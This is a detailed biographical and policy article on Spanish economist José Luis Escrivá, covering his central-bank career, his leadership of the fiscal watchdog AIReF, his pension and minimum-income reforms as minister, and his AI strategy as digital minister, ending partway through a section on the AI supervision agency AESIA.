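# José Luis Escrivá: economist, fiscal watchdog, minister and governor of the Bank of Spain

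## From central bank economist to first head of Spain's fiscal watchdog, 1984–2020

José Luis Escrivá Belmonte, born in Albacete on 5 December 1960, is a Spanish economist who has been governor of the Bank of Spain since September 2024. He came straight from the cabinet of Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, where he had run the social security ministry and then the digital ministry. Before that he spent almost six years as the first president of AIReF, the Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility, which checks the government's forecasts and budgets. He spent most of his earlier career in central banking.

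The Bank of Spain (Banco de España) is the country's central bank. Since Spain joined the euro, the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt has set interest rates for the whole euro area, and the governor of the Bank of Spain sits on it by right. At home, the Bank supervises banks and advises the government. AIReF is Spain's fiscal council, a public body independent of the government that assesses public finances but does not set taxes or spending. The conservative People's Party (PP) governed under Mariano Rajoy until 2018, and the Socialist Party (PSOE) has led the government since, under Pedro Sánchez. A PP government chose Escrivá for AIReF, and Sánchez chose him for all his later posts.

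### Central banks and BBVA

According to the Bank of Spain's CV of its governor, *José Luis Escrivá*, he graduated in economics with honours from Madrid's Complutense University in 1984 and taught there as an assistant lecturer until 1986. He also took the courses required for a doctorate, though the CV lists no doctorate, and studied econometrics at the Bank's training centre. The Bank hired him in 1985 as a junior economist in its forecasting department. Two years later he moved to monetary and financial studies, where he headed the research division from 1989 to 1992.

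In 1993 he became an adviser to the committee of EU central bank governors, and in 1994 to the European Monetary Institute, which prepared the single currency until the ECB replaced it in 1998. By 1996 he was back in Madrid as deputy director of monetary and financial studies.

His research from these years is about how a central bank's decisions reach the rest of the economy. He wrote in 1990 on how central banks set and pursue monetary targets. Four years later Escrivá and Haldane (1994), in *The interest rate transmission mechanism*, took up the question of how fast, and how strongly, a change in monetary policy affects output and prices in Spain, sector by sector. (Andrew Haldane later became chief economist of the Bank of England.) They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which every variable depends on its own past and on the past of all the others:

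y(t) = A₁·y(t−1) + … + Aₚ·y(t−p) + u(t)

Here y(t) is the list of variables at time t, such as interest rates, credit, output and prices. The matrices A hold the estimated links between them, and u(t) is whatever the past does not explain. The economist introduces an unexpected change in policy and traces its effects through the equations, period by period. Escrivá and Haldane wanted to know both the final effect on prices and the channels that carried it, because a central bank that steers by an intermediate target, such as money growth, needs to know that its decisions really affect inflation through that target. Their estimates are conditional on the policy change being exogenous, that is, not itself a reaction to the economy. This condition is a weakness of the method, since central banks tend to raise rates when they see inflation coming.

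Escrivá became head of the ECB's monetary policy division in 2000, according to the Bank of Spain. His government CV, La Moncloa's *Minister for Digital Transformation and Public Function*, gives 1999, but it also lists him as an adviser to the European Monetary Institute until 1999, a year after it closed. The Bank's version is more detailed and fits the history better. The job was a staff post, since the ECB's Governing Council decides monetary policy. His boss was Ottmar Issing, the German economist who sat on the ECB's first executive board. In *Ceremony of taking up of office as Governor* (2024), Escrivá recalled that when he became governor, Issing told him, "Don't forget what you have learned".

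BBVA, one of Spain's largest banks, made him chief economist and head of research in 2004. He later ran its public finance area, from 2010 according to the World Economic Forum's *José Luis Escrivá* and from 2011 according to the Bank of Spain. His eight years at BBVA are his only private-sector experience. In 2012 he became chief representative for the Americas at the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution that serves central banks. He stayed until the Spanish government needed someone to set up a fiscal council.

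### Why Spain created AIReF

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 caps deficits at 3% of GDP and public debt at 60%. According to *Assessing the role of Spain's AIReF* (Kasperskaya and Xifré, 2018), nearly half of the member states, including France and Germany, broke the debt rule in most years between 1999 and 2014. Economists speak of a "deficit bias" because politicians gain from spending today and leave their successors to pay, and optimistic forecasts make this easier. A fiscal council cannot forbid any of this, but it can make it more damaging to a government's reputation. After the debt crisis, a 2013 EU regulation required every euro-area country to have an independent body of this kind to monitor its fiscal rules.

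Spain had already amended Article 135 of its constitution in September 2011. The new text bars the state and the regions from running structural deficits (deficits adjusted for the business cycle) above the EU's limits. An organic law of November 2013 created AIReF to monitor compliance by the state, the regions, the municipalities and the social security system. Kopits (2024), in *Ten years of AIReF*, considers this breadth of coverage unique in the world. The coverage matters because Spain's regions and municipalities do more than half of public spending.

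The cabinet appoints AIReF's president on the finance minister's proposal, after consulting Parliament, for a single six-year term. Candidates need at least ten years' experience in analysing public finances. Rajoy's government nominated Escrivá, and the finance committee of Congress, the lower house, confirmed him in February 2014. The finance minister was Cristóbal Montoro, whose ministry AIReF took to court the following year.

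AIReF's design had a weakness. The law guarantees its independence and forbids its president and staff to take instructions, and most of its money comes from a levy on the administrations it supervises. But for organisational and budgetary purposes it belongs to the finance ministry. The European Commission's *Country annex Spain* (2017) adds that a president can lose the post for a serious breach of duty, and that the finance minister judges what counts as one, after hearings in Parliament. The ministry also held most of the data AIReF needed, and was the one AIReF would criticise most often.

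### What AIReF does with a budget

AIReF did not really start working until the autumn of 2014, and Escrivá gave Congress his first annual account in March 2015. A study made with the help of the International Monetary Fund had estimated that AIReF needed about 65 staff, but the government approved only 31 posts besides the four-member management committee. The Bank of Spain lent five experts free of charge (Congreso de los Diputados, 2015).

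AIReF works mostly from official data. Under *Orden HAP/1287/2015, de 23 de junio* (2015), a ministerial order published in the state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, the finance ministry gives it access to the monthly accounts of the state, the regions and social security, the figures on budget execution, the draft budget with its supporting documents, and the medium-term plan that Spain sends to Brussels each spring. AIReF uses these to produce a series of compulsory reports each year. In spring it examines the previous year's results and the medium-term plan. In July it estimates how likely each administration is to meet its targets for the current year, as in its *Informe de cumplimiento esperado del objetivo* (2016). In the autumn it assesses the government's economic forecasts and the draft budgets for the coming year. It can also issue opinions on its own initiative, within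 the subjects listed in the law, and for some years it checked the annual pension increase.

Escrivá valued predictability highly. AIReF published its methods before its reports and sent them in advance to the administrations concerned, so that an outside expert could repeat the exercise. It also chose not to publish its own macroeconomic forecast. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suggested that it revisit this choice from time to time. AIReF replied in its *Recommendations from the OECD external evaluation* (2018) that it did not want to compete with the official forecasts and preferred to judge them and the uncertainty around them. Kopits nonetheless reports that before the pandemic AIReF's macroeconomic forecasts were more accurate than those of the government, the Bank of Spain and the European Commission. This finding is encouraging but not settled, because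 he gives the ranking without the size of the errors and did his fieldwork at AIReF's invitation.

An administration that receives a recommendation in one of the compulsory reports must "comply or explain". If it does not follow the advice, it must explain why in a written report, add this to the file and inform AIReF. Opinions and guidance on good practice carry no such duty. The law did not require anyone to publish the explanations, so the Spanish authorities promised the Commission in July 2016 that they would put them online.

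Kopits, looking back over ten years, describes the results of comply-or-explain as mixed. Kasperskaya and Xifré counted 212 recommendations, proposals and pieces of guidance from AIReF between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 145 called for a response, 46 of them about missing information and 99 about substance. More than half of the 212 went to the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda). Escrivá told Congress that dialogue after the first year's recommendations had been "escaso" (scant), which he attributed more to unfamiliarity than to ill will. In one cool reply, the ministry pointed out that AIReF had no power to make rules and that nobody had a legal duty to follow its internal procedure for tracking recommendations.

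The 2015 budget was AIReF's first full test. In September 2014 it endorsed the government's economic forecasts, including 2% growth, as probable. In October it judged the deficit target of 4.2% of GDP "very demanding". Meeting it required the 2014 deficit to come in at its own target of 5.5%, the economy to grow as forecast, social security revenue to meet expectations, and savings that seemed possible in the state budget to materialise. AIReF also saw a high risk that seven regions would miss their 2014 targets, and recommended the law's preventive measures, which would have started corrections early.

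By March 2015 the economy was growing noticeably faster than planned and interest rates had fallen further than expected. Escrivá kept the verdict because new spending since October tended to cancel the gains. According to the Ministerio de Hacienda, the official growth forecast for 2015 rose to 2.9% in April and 3.3% by July. The deficit still ended the year at around 5% of GDP, well above the target. AIReF had endorsed a growth forecast that proved much too low, but it was right about the deficit. Stronger growth should have made the target easier to reach, so the miss supports AIReF's doubts about the budget itself.

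### The dispute over data

In its first autumn, AIReF lacked the data to assess any single region. On 15 October 2014, the date set by law for its report on the coming year's budgets, it had only combined totals for the regions and for the municipalities. It had to publish a supplementary report once the figures arrived.

The organic law entitles AIReF to the economic and financial information it needs. The statute that the cabinet approved in March 2014 narrowed this by excluding notes, drafts, opinions and internal reports. The ministerial order of June 2015 narrowed it again. Under the order, AIReF could not obtain information that no law or regulation required anyone to produce, or information it requested before the legal deadline for producing it. It also had to send its requests first to an office inside the finance ministry. The rule on deadlines hurts AIReF because its warnings are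 most useful before Parliament votes.

In November 2015 AIReF took the ministry to the Audiencia Nacional, the court in Madrid that hears challenges to ministers' decisions. It accused Montoro of overstepping his authority and obstructing access to regional and local data, according to *Spain's Fiscal Authority lodges complaint against Montoro for concealing information about deficit* (2015), the Catalan newspaper *Ara*'s summary of reporting by *El Mundo*. The lawsuit was unusual because AIReF was less than two years old and formally belonged to the ministry.

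The decisive pressure came from the European Commission. In February 2017, reviewing how Spain had carried out the EU's fiscal treaty, it found that the exceptions could "unduly narrow down the scope of information" available to AIReF, and it made its approval of the Spanish arrangements conditional on a change. Three weeks later Montoro signed an order, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden HFP/232/2017, de 14 de marzo* (2017), repealing three articles of the 2015 text, including those on the ministry's central office and on requests for additional data. He did not concede any illegality, and the order's preamble quotes the Commission but refers to no court judgment.

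Article 1 still excluded notes and drafts. In July 2017 the ministry proposed removing the same limit from AIReF's statute, allowing AIReF to send its requests directly to any administration, and regulating the publication of the "explain" reports, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del Real Decreto* (2017). The government amended the statute in 2018.

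On paper, then, AIReF won most of what it had asked for, but practice lagged behind. The OECD advised AIReF and the ministry to sign a memorandum on what data AIReF needs and how quickly it should get them, and a parliamentary committee repeated the advice in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 9 de mayo de 2018* (2018). AIReF had already proposed one several times. Six years later, Kopits found such agreements only with the tax and social security authorities. The finance ministry was still sending regional data in aggregate, and the economy ministry was delivering data and forecasts after AIReF's deadline for endorsing them. Senior officials told him a memorandum was unnecessary because AIReF could see relevant information as soon as the public could, a weak argument given that AIReF has to report before the vote.

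Kopits also found no evidence that any government had tried to influence AIReF's opinions. This finding is compatible with the quarrel over data, since a ministry can weaken a watchdog without telling it what to write. In 2024, Escrivá called guarding AIReF's independence "a singular challenge from day one".

### Wider work, and an objection from the left

Escrivá had promised Congress an outside evaluation halfway through his term. The OECD's *Review of the Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility* (2017) judged AIReF's work to be in line with good practice in approach, rigour and transparency. It raised some concern about AIReF's growing list of tasks, and advised it to take on new ones only with matching resources and to use outside contractors sparingly.

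The advice was directly relevant to the spending reviews, the largest addition to AIReF's work. A spending review asks whether a public programme achieves its purpose and whether the same result could cost less. The government entrusted the reviews to AIReF, which examined employment programmes and prescription medicines outside hospitals, among other areas. It delivered the first stage, seven projects, in 2019 and began a second, according to its *Annual report 2019*. AIReF responded to the OECD's concern by expanding its permanent staff and contracting out specific tasks while keeping control of the analysis. The reviews also changed its role somewhat, since it now advised governments on how to spend, at their request, as well as assessing their budgets.

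From 2015 to 2019 Escrivá was also the first chair of the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, in which national fiscal councils exchange expertise and pool resources. Members re-elected him in 2017, and the Irish economist Seamus Coffey succeeded him in November 2019. The network, which had no authority over national budgets, let members compare how they were treated at home. This was useful to Escrivá, who was in open dispute with Spain's finance ministry.

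Critics on the left complained that AIReF, created in the middle of austerity, measured how far each administration was from its deficit target but said nothing about how the cuts affected people. This description is largely fair. In his 2015 account to Congress, Escrivá acknowledged that Spain had cut its deficit in a particularly adverse economy, but he described the new employment programme and the relief for indebted households as measures that increased spending, and did not discuss whether they were worth the money.

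The law left him limited room to do otherwise. AIReF exists to ensure compliance with Article 135, and its own-initiative opinions have to stay within the fields the law lists. Only one of its compulsory tasks gave him more room. Article 135 allows a larger deficit in an emergency that seriously harms the country's economic or social sustainability, and AIReF must report on whether such an emergency exists. But the Spanish authorities had told the Commission that they read "social sustainability" narrowly, as exceptional costs tied to the survival of the state and a minimum of public services, so ordinary hardship from budget cuts would hardly qualify.

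AIReF also carried out studies on request, which gave it wider scope. Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, had brought a popular legislative initiative for a minimum income before Parliament, and AIReF was asked to examine the existing schemes. It published the study in June 2019. Seven months later, a few weeks before his term at AIReF was due to end, Escrivá joined Sánchez's cabinet as the minister responsible for designing such a benefit.

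## Pensions, minimum income and self-employed contributions, 2020–2023

Escrivá became minister of inclusion, social security and migration on 13 January 2020, as an independent in Sánchez's coalition with the left-wing Unidas Podemos. On 5 March he presented his plans to the parliamentary committee on the Toledo Pact, the cross-party agreement that has guided Spanish pension reform since 1995. According to a Ministerio de Inclusión press release (2020), he wanted a lasting law to protect pensioners' purchasing power, and stronger incentives to bring the real retirement age closer to the legal one. His slides, *Comisión de Seguimiento y Evaluación de los Acuerdos del Pacto de Toledo* (2020), included the heading "La Seguridad Social es solvente" (social security is solvent). Nine days later the government declared a state of emergency over Covid-19, which delayed work on pensions.

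### The pandemic and the minimum living income

Escrivá's first task was to keep people on company payrolls. Under the furlough scheme, known as ERTE, firms suspended contracts or cut hours instead of dismissing staff. The state paid furloughed workers unemployment benefit, and his ministry waived much of their employers' social security contributions. More than three million workers were on furlough at the peak in spring 2020.

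The pandemic also sped up work on the minimum living income (ingreso mínimo vital), which the cabinet approved on 29 May 2020. Until then, the regions had run their own minimum income schemes, which varied widely. The new benefit is national and permanent, and it tops up a household's income to a guaranteed level. In 2020 this level was about €462 a month for an adult living alone, plus 30% of that for each additional household member, up to a limit. A couple with two children was therefore guaranteed about €877 a month, and received €377 if it earned €500. Applicants also had to pass an assets test.

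The government promised that the minimum income benefit would reach 850,000 households. By March 2021 it had reached about 210,000, home to 565,000 people, and paid an average of €459 a month. Part of the shortfall was administrative, because officials had to process a large number of claims while their offices were closed, and they rejected most of them. But AIReF's first evaluation of the scheme, in July 2022, found a larger problem in the number of eligible households that had not applied. It estimated that some 700,000 households were entitled to the benefit and 284,000 were receiving it at the end of 2021, while about 400,000, or 57% of those entitled, had not applied.

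This is an awkward result for a minister who had run AIReF's own study of minimum incomes. Even a well-designed formula doesn't help households that never apply, and more than half of eligible households still didn't, according to AIReF's later evaluations. The number of recipients has grown nonetheless, passing 700,000 households and two million people in 2025. These totals can't be compared directly with the original promise, because they include families who receive only a child supplement that the government added later.

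People who wanted to apply for the minimum income or a pension often struggled to see an official. Social security offices switched to an appointment system during the pandemic and kept it afterwards. Users complained that no appointments were available, and the national ombudsman took up their complaints.

### What he had recommended at AIReF

Escrivá had published a position on pensions before he became minister. On 9 January 2019 he signed AIReF's *Opinión sobre la sostenibilidad del sistema de Seguridad Social*, which treats the system's finances as two separate problems.

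The immediate problem was a structural social security deficit of 1.3% to 1.5% of GDP. AIReF blamed the collapse of contributions after 2008, not ageing, and proposed to close the gap by moving costs to the State budget, including social security's running costs, hiring subsidies and parental leave. This would not reduce Spain's total public deficit. AIReF argued that the split between administrations is partly an arbitrary result of accounting, and that a permanent social security deficit needlessly frightens pensioners and contributors.

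The long-term problem was the retirement of the baby boomers. In its central scenario, AIReF expected pension spending to rise from 10.6% of GDP in 2018 to 13.4% in 2048. That projection already included savings from two earlier reforms. The 2011 reform raised the legal retirement age to 67 in stages, and the 2013 reform created a "sustainability factor", which would have reduced each new pension as life expectancy rose, so that a longer retirement cost the system roughly the same in total.

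The 2013 reform also set annual pension increases by a formula based on the system's balance. AIReF calculated that, without new revenue, the formula would have held increases to 0.25% every year. Pension spending in 2048 would have been 11.3% of GDP instead of 13.4%, but the average pension would have fallen to 45% of the average wage instead of 53%. AIReF considered this politically unsustainable because governments would have too strong an incentive to undo the cuts once they began to hurt.

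It preferred two gradual changes. Raising the age at which people actually retire by one year would save between 0.4 and 1.2 points of GDP in 2048. Calculating pensions on the last 35 years of contributions instead of the last 25 would save another 0.5 points, since most people earn less early in their careers.

### The 2021 and 2023 laws

In December 2021, Law 21/2021 linked pensions to inflation again. Each January, pensions rise by the average of the twelve annual inflation rates up to the previous November. The increase for 2026 was 2.7%, according to the Congreso de los Diputados. The law also strengthened the incentives to retire later. It replaced the sustainability factor, which had never come into force, with the intergenerational equity mechanism, an extra contribution that goes into the pension reserve fund.

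The second round came in March 2023 with *Real Decreto-ley 2/2023, de 16 de marzo*, published in the BOE, the state gazette. In its preamble, the government argues that the sustainability factor condemned the young to more modest pensions, while the new contribution preserves the current system for them. But the young also pay for this through most of their working lives.

The decree doubled the mechanism's eventual rate. It started at 0.6% of the salary on which workers pay contributions in 2023, rises by a tenth of a point each year to 1.2% in 2029, and stays there until 2050. For 2026, BOE's *Orden PJC/297/2026, de 30 de marzo* (2026) sets it at 0.90%, of which the employer pays 0.75% and the worker 0.15%. Take someone who earns €30,000 a year, or €2,500 a month with the extra payments spread over twelve months:

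- employer: €2,500 × 0.75% = €18.75 a month
- worker: €2,500 × 0.15% = €3.75 a month
- total: €22.50 a month, or €270 a year

At the final rate of 1.2%, the same salary would yield €30 a month. The worker's share is small, but economists generally expect employers to recover part of their share through lower pay rises.

Higher earners face two further charges. Ordinary contributions are charged only on earnings up to a ceiling, which is €5,101.20 a month in 2026. From 2024 to 2050 this ceiling rises each year by 1.2 percentage points more than pensions do. With inflation at 2%, it would end up about 37% higher in real terms. The maximum pension gains only about 3% in real terms by 2050 and does most of its catching up after that. In the preamble, the government acknowledges that it wants the extra money while the baby boomers are drawing their pensions and is putting off the cost of the larger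 pensions that go with it.

The second charge is the solidarity contribution on the part of a salary above the ceiling. In 2026 the rates are 1.15%, 1.25% and 1.46%, depending on how far the salary exceeds the ceiling. On a salary of €8,000 a month, the contribution is about €36, most of it from the employer. By 2045 the rates will be between 5.5% and 7%.

The new rule bases pensions on the last 29 years of contributions, excluding the worst 24 months, which leaves 27 years. Spain is phasing it in between 2026 and 2037. Social security calculates each pension under both the new rule and the old 25-year rule and applies whichever result is higher, so retirees don't have to choose. The old rule is fully guaranteed until 2040 and is then phased out, leaving only the new rule from 2044. The decree also raised minimum pensions and the supplement that narrows the gap between men's and women's pensions,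 and it filled more of the gaps in women's contribution records.

Congress ratified the decree on 30 March 2023 with 179 votes out of 350. According to the Ministerio de Inclusión's *El Congreso de los Diputados convalida el Real Decreto-ley* (2023), Escrivá said that it "eliminates the uncertainty of pensioners". This is fair for pensioners, but contributors gained no such certainty, because the decree also provides for their payments to rise if pension finances turn out worse than projected.

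### Self-employed workers and migrants

Until 2023, Spain's self-employed workers (autónomos) chose the income on which they paid contributions, within limits. Most chose the minimum, paying about €294 a month in 2022, and so got small pensions. In July 2022, after fourteen months of talks, Escrivá agreed with their associations to tie contributions to real net income, in fifteen bands. By 2025 the minimum monthly contribution was to be €200 for those earning up to €670 a month and €590 for those earning more than €6,000.

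The bands in the 2026 order work the same way. Each has a minimum base, to which social security applies a combined rate of 31.5%, as shown in Fraternidad-Muprespa's *Bases de cotización 2026* (2026):

| Net monthly income | Minimum base | Minimum monthly payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to €670 | €653.59 | €205.88 |
| Over €1,500, up to €1,700 | €960.78 | €302.65 |
| Over €6,000 | €1,928.10 | €607.35 |

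The lowest earners now pay less than the old monthly minimum of €294, and the highest pay about twice that amount. But the system is still far from charging everyone the same share of income. Someone earning €670 a month pays at least 31%, while someone earning just over €6,000 pays about 10%. Workers can choose a higher contribution base within their income band to earn a better pension.

In its 2026 assessment, AIReF estimated that the reform of self-employed contributions would improve the pension system's finances by an average of 0.3% of GDP between 2022 and 2050, according to Pension Policy International's *Spain. AIReF confirms that the pension reform does not guarantee sustainability*. Critics objected that the reform could hardly help because most of the self-employed would pay less, but in these projections the increases for higher earners evidently outweigh the reductions for lower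 earners.

Escrivá also tried to bring in more contributors. In July 2022 the government changed the migration rules so that foreigners who had lived in Spain without papers for two years could get residence if they committed to training. The changes also made it easier for foreign students to work.

### Did he reverse himself?

Escrivá's changes to indexation were mostly consistent with his earlier advice, although critics have accused him of legislating the opposite of what he had recommended. AIReF had rejected the 0.25% formula in 2019, and although it mentioned alternatives to inflation, such as linking pensions to GDP or to contributions, it left the choice to the Toledo Pact. He was also consistent in moving costs to the State budget and in encouraging people to retire later. Tododisca reports that AIReF estimates his reform will raise the average retirement age from 65.2 to 66.2 by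 2035, which is the one extra year he had asked for, if as many people postpone retirement as AIReF assumes.

Escrivá had proposed calculating pensions over 35 years to save money, but he legislated 27 of the last 29, with the old rule as a guarantee for almost two decades. As long as everyone gets the better of the two results, the change cannot lower anybody's pension. He also repealed the sustainability factor, one of the savings on which AIReF's central scenario depended, and replaced the lost savings with higher contributions, which had hardly figured in AIReF's long-term proposals. Nicolás Bernad, a professor of labour law at Zaragoza, calls the two laws a timid attempt to contain the problem that acts only on revenue. Instituto Santalucía (2025), a research institute belonging to an insurer with pension plans to sell, accurately describes a break with every reform since 1985, all of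 which had tried to slow the growth of spending.

So the charge is about half right, and it holds for the measures that would have saved money most reliably. His best defence is that a minister needs votes. AIReF itself had insisted in 2019 that a reform should be politically feasible and have the widest possible consensus, and a 35-year period was unlikely to win over Podemos or the unions.

But the 2023 decree had narrow support too. The unions CCOO and UGT agreed to it without the employers, and it passed with 179 votes, four more than half of Congress. The heaviest contributions do not begin until the 2030s and 2040s. AIReF had objected that governments would abandon the 0.25% formula once it became painful, and much the same could happen to a solidarity contribution of 7%.

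### The spending rule and the verdicts on sustainability

The 2023 decree gave AIReF the task of checking the results every three years, starting in March 2025. The test covers average figures for 2022 to 2050. If G is gross public spending on pensions and R is the new revenue from measures taken since 2020, both as a percentage of GDP, the rule comes down to

G − R ≤ 13.3

The decree expresses this as a limit of 15% on gross spending, assuming 1.7% of new revenue, and adjusts the limit if the revenue differs. If spending is too high, the government must negotiate a correction and send Parliament a bill by 30 September. If no law is in force by 1 January, the equity mechanism's rate rises automatically to cover a fifth of the excess, and another fifth each year after that until the excess is corrected. Employers and workers therefore pay for the default adjustment, and pensions stay as they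 are.

Spain narrowly passed the pension spending test in March 2025. AIReF put net spending at 13.2% of GDP, according to BOE (2025), so the government did not have to act. But Cristina Herrero, Escrivá's successor as AIReF's president, said that "the dynamics of pensions are now worse than before" his reforms, as quoted in Pension Policy International's *Spanish pension system’s sustainability ‘not improved’ after reforms say Airef*. AIReF expected spending to grow by 3.4 points of GDP by 2050, up from the three points it had estimated two years earlier.

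The 13.3% limit comes from a commitment that the government made to the European Commission in exchange for recovery funds, as CaixaBank Research explains, and passing the test shows only that Spain has kept to it. The 29-year average also obscures the rise in spending. Crónica Económica puts gross spending at 12.7% of GDP in 2022 and 16.1% in 2050, with an average of 14.6%. Lower spending in the early years offsets higher spending later in the test, but it does not provide money to pay for pensions in 2050.

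AIReF updated the exercise in May 2026, under a new president, Inés Olóndriz. It raised expected revenue to 1.6% of GDP, which brought net spending down to 13%. The equity mechanism accounts for 0.4 points of that revenue. AIReF still projected public debt of 123% of GDP in 2050 if policies do not change, and criticised the rule for giving a "partial view", according to Ara's *The pension system gets a bare pass in a new exam* (2026). The government maintained that the sustainability of pensions was "assured".

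The European Commission projects that pension spending will rise from 13.1% of GDP in 2022 to 17.3% by around 2050, according to El Cronista. Part of the difference from AIReF's projection comes from the starting point, but the increase is also larger, at 4.2 points against 3.4. In 2023 the Bank of Spain, then under Escrivá's predecessor Pablo Hernández de Cos, warned that the new revenue would cover only part of the extra spending from indexation and the end of the sustainability factor. All three institutions think the reforms left a gap, though they disagree about its size.

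The government's case rests largely on jobs and on the reserve fund. Calvo (2026), in *¿Son sostenibles las pensiones?*, a paper for the economic think tank Fedea, sets out the figures that ministers used before the general election of 29 November 2026: 22.4 million people in work and registered with social security, 2.51 contributors per pensioner, and a fund that would end the year with about €20 billion, up from little more than €2 billion in 2019. Calvo accepts these figures but considers them incomplete. The fund held €66.8 billion in 2011, and €20 billion would pay for less than two months of pensions. The State also covers the gap between contributions and contributory pensions, which is close to 4% of GDP and has widened during years of record employment, according to García-Juez (2026), in *Fedea ofrece una ducha fría a los políticos*, a news report on the same paper.

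Calvo doesn't expect Spain to stop paying pensions. He asks who finances the guarantee and what the State gives up to provide it. This is a better question than whether the system is "solvent", the word Escrivá used in 2020, because the Treasury can keep a pension system solvent for a very long time by taking money from other public spending. By October 2026 AIReF was asking for a new version of the spending rule, and Carlos Cuerpo, a minister in Sánchez's government, had admitted that pensions needed "reforms", according to El Español's *¿Son viables las pensiones?* (2026).

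## The digital ministry and his public statements on artificial intelligence

When Sánchez formed a new government in November 2023, he moved Escrivá from social security to a new ministry for digital transformation. A month later Sánchez added the civil service to the ministry. Escrivá, whose previous ministry had drawn complaints about its appointment system, told Congress in January 2024 that citizens should be able to choose how they deal with public offices. He left after a little over nine months to become governor of the Bank of Spain.

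Two large pieces of Spain's AI policy predate him. One is the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses, imposes strict conditions on "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, requires disclosure that some others, such as chatbots, are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Spain held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where national governments negotiate, in the second half of 2023. Carme Artigas, secretary of state for digitalisation and AI since 2020, led the talks for the Council, and negotiators reached a deal in the second week of December. Escrivá had been her minister for less than three weeks by then, so he can claim little credit for the text.

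The other is AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The previous government had already created it in law, chosen A Coruña as its seat and approved its statute in August 2023. Escrivá still had to find it a director and staff.

Escrivá set out his own programme on 29 January 2024, when he proposed three broad agreements to a congressional committee: on promoting AI and its ethical use, on the country's technological capacity, and on reforming public administration. He also promised a cybersecurity law and rules for building data centres sustainably, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Escrivá propone tres grandes consensos* (2024). The cabinet did not approve a draft of the cybersecurity law until January 2025, four months after he left. His successor, Óscar López, kept the three headings and told the Congreso de los Diputados in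 October 2024 that he would continue in the direction Escrivá had set.

### The AI Strategy 2024

Escrivá's main act as digital minister was the AI Strategy 2024, which the cabinet approved on 14 May. El Cronista reported that he had announced it days earlier, with €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, at an event held by Ametic, the digital industry's employers' association. The government said this was in addition to €600 million it had already mobilised.

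The strategy has three axes. The first is capacity: supercomputers, data centres, language models and trained people. The second is the use of AI in public administration and in companies, together with cybersecurity. The third is transparent and ethical AI, which the government entrusted mainly to AESIA. Casadomo, a trade news site, gives these amounts:

| Purpose | € million |
|---|---:|
| Extra supercomputing capacity | 90 |
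| Scholarships, vocational training and teacher training | 160 |
| Kit Consulting: advice for small firms on adopting AI | 300 |
| Kit Digital: AI products for small firms and the self-employed | 350 |
| NextTech: finance for companies that develop AI | 400 |
| Total of these items | 1,300 |

The government also planned to use up to €300 million from the EU's regional development fund for training and to help firms adopt AI. That would bring the total to €1.6 billion, so either some of the regional money overlaps with the other lines or the headline figure of €1.5 billion is approximate. Most of the strategy's money was for getting Spanish firms to use or sell AI. The three programmes for companies add up to €1.05 billion, about 70% of the €1.5 billion, while supercomputing gets 6%.

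This was extra money for AI but mostly not for the Spanish State, because the bulk came from the EU recovery plan and its addendum, which Brussels had approved in October 2023, before Escrivá arrived. The addendum consisted largely of loans, which Spain has to repay. Some of the programmes had also been launched or announced earlier. Kit Digital had been giving small firms grants for websites and software since 2022, and Escrivá added AI products to it. He had already presented NextTech to Congress in January as a €4 billion fund for innovative technology in general. Kit Consulting was a newer idea, and a sensible one, since a small firm that doesn't know what AI could do for it will have trouble choosing a product.

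When Escrivá left in September, the PP said that his ministry had paid out only 0.71% of its European funds for 2024. That would be very low even for September, since ministries make many of their payments late in the year. But a ministry first sets money aside, then commits it to a project or a grant, and pays only when the recipient has met the conditions, so it can have committed a lot of money but paid out little of it.

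The figures López gave Congress in October neither confirm nor refute the PP's 0.71% claim, because they cover grants awarded and the PP was referring to payments. He reported more than 485,000 Kit Digital grants, worth over €2 billion, but that total dates back to the programme's launch, well before Escrivá took over the digital ministry. Kit Consulting had received more than 10,500 applications since June and awarded just over 3,000 grants. The 0.71% is best treated as an opposition party's claim, though Kit Consulting's slow start is consistent with it.

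At the Ametic event, Escrivá also announced 500 doctoral and postdoctoral grants in AI for €120 million. A year later the ministry described what looks like the same scheme, still costing €120 million, as four-year contracts for only 374 experts (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025).

### ALIA and the share of Spanish

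ALIA is a family of language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions, summarise or translate. The best-known models are trained mostly on English. The Spanish government wanted a public alternative with more than 20% of its training text in Spanish and the co-official languages, such as Catalan, Basque and Galician. It expected this to reduce bias and make the models more useful to Spanish companies and public offices. Fifteen institutions joined the agreement that governs the work, including the Basque language technology centre HiTZ and a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela.

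Under the plan, the first results were due by the end of summer 2024. Sánchez presented the models in January 2025, when Escrivá was already at the Bank of Spain. In May 2025 the ministry put the share of Spanish and the other official languages at about 20%, close to what it had promised.

Escrivá promoted ALIA abroad as having a higher share of Spanish than existing models, which is a weaker argument than he made it sound because a model also benefits from the total amount of text. A model trained on 10 trillion words, 20% of them Spanish, has the same two trillion words of Spanish as one trained on 40 trillion, 5% of them Spanish, but the larger model has far more text in other languages. A large foreign model can therefore be better at Spanish even if Spanish makes up a much smaller share of its training text. The case for public collection is stronger for Basque or Galician, where text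 is scarce and commercial developers have less reason to look for it. The government also made ALIA open, so a public office can run it on its own computers without sending citizens' data to a foreign supplier.

### What he wanted from AESIA

On 19 June 2024 Escrivá presented AESIA in A Coruña. He called it a pioneer in Europe, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *AESIA is a pioneer in Europe* (2024), though the agency was only about to start selecting its specialists. His slides (La Moncloa, *AESIA*) set out an ambitious list of tasks.

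The most concrete task was enforcing the AI Act in Spain. AESIA would check high-risk systems, such as those employers use to hire and promote staff or lenders use to assess borrowers, and coordinate the authorities responsible for particular sectors. It would be Brussels' single point of contact and sit on the European AI Board with other national authorities. The Commission's AI Office would handle the general-purpose models on which many other products rely. AESIA would also run a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies test a system before selling it and learn how to comply with the law.

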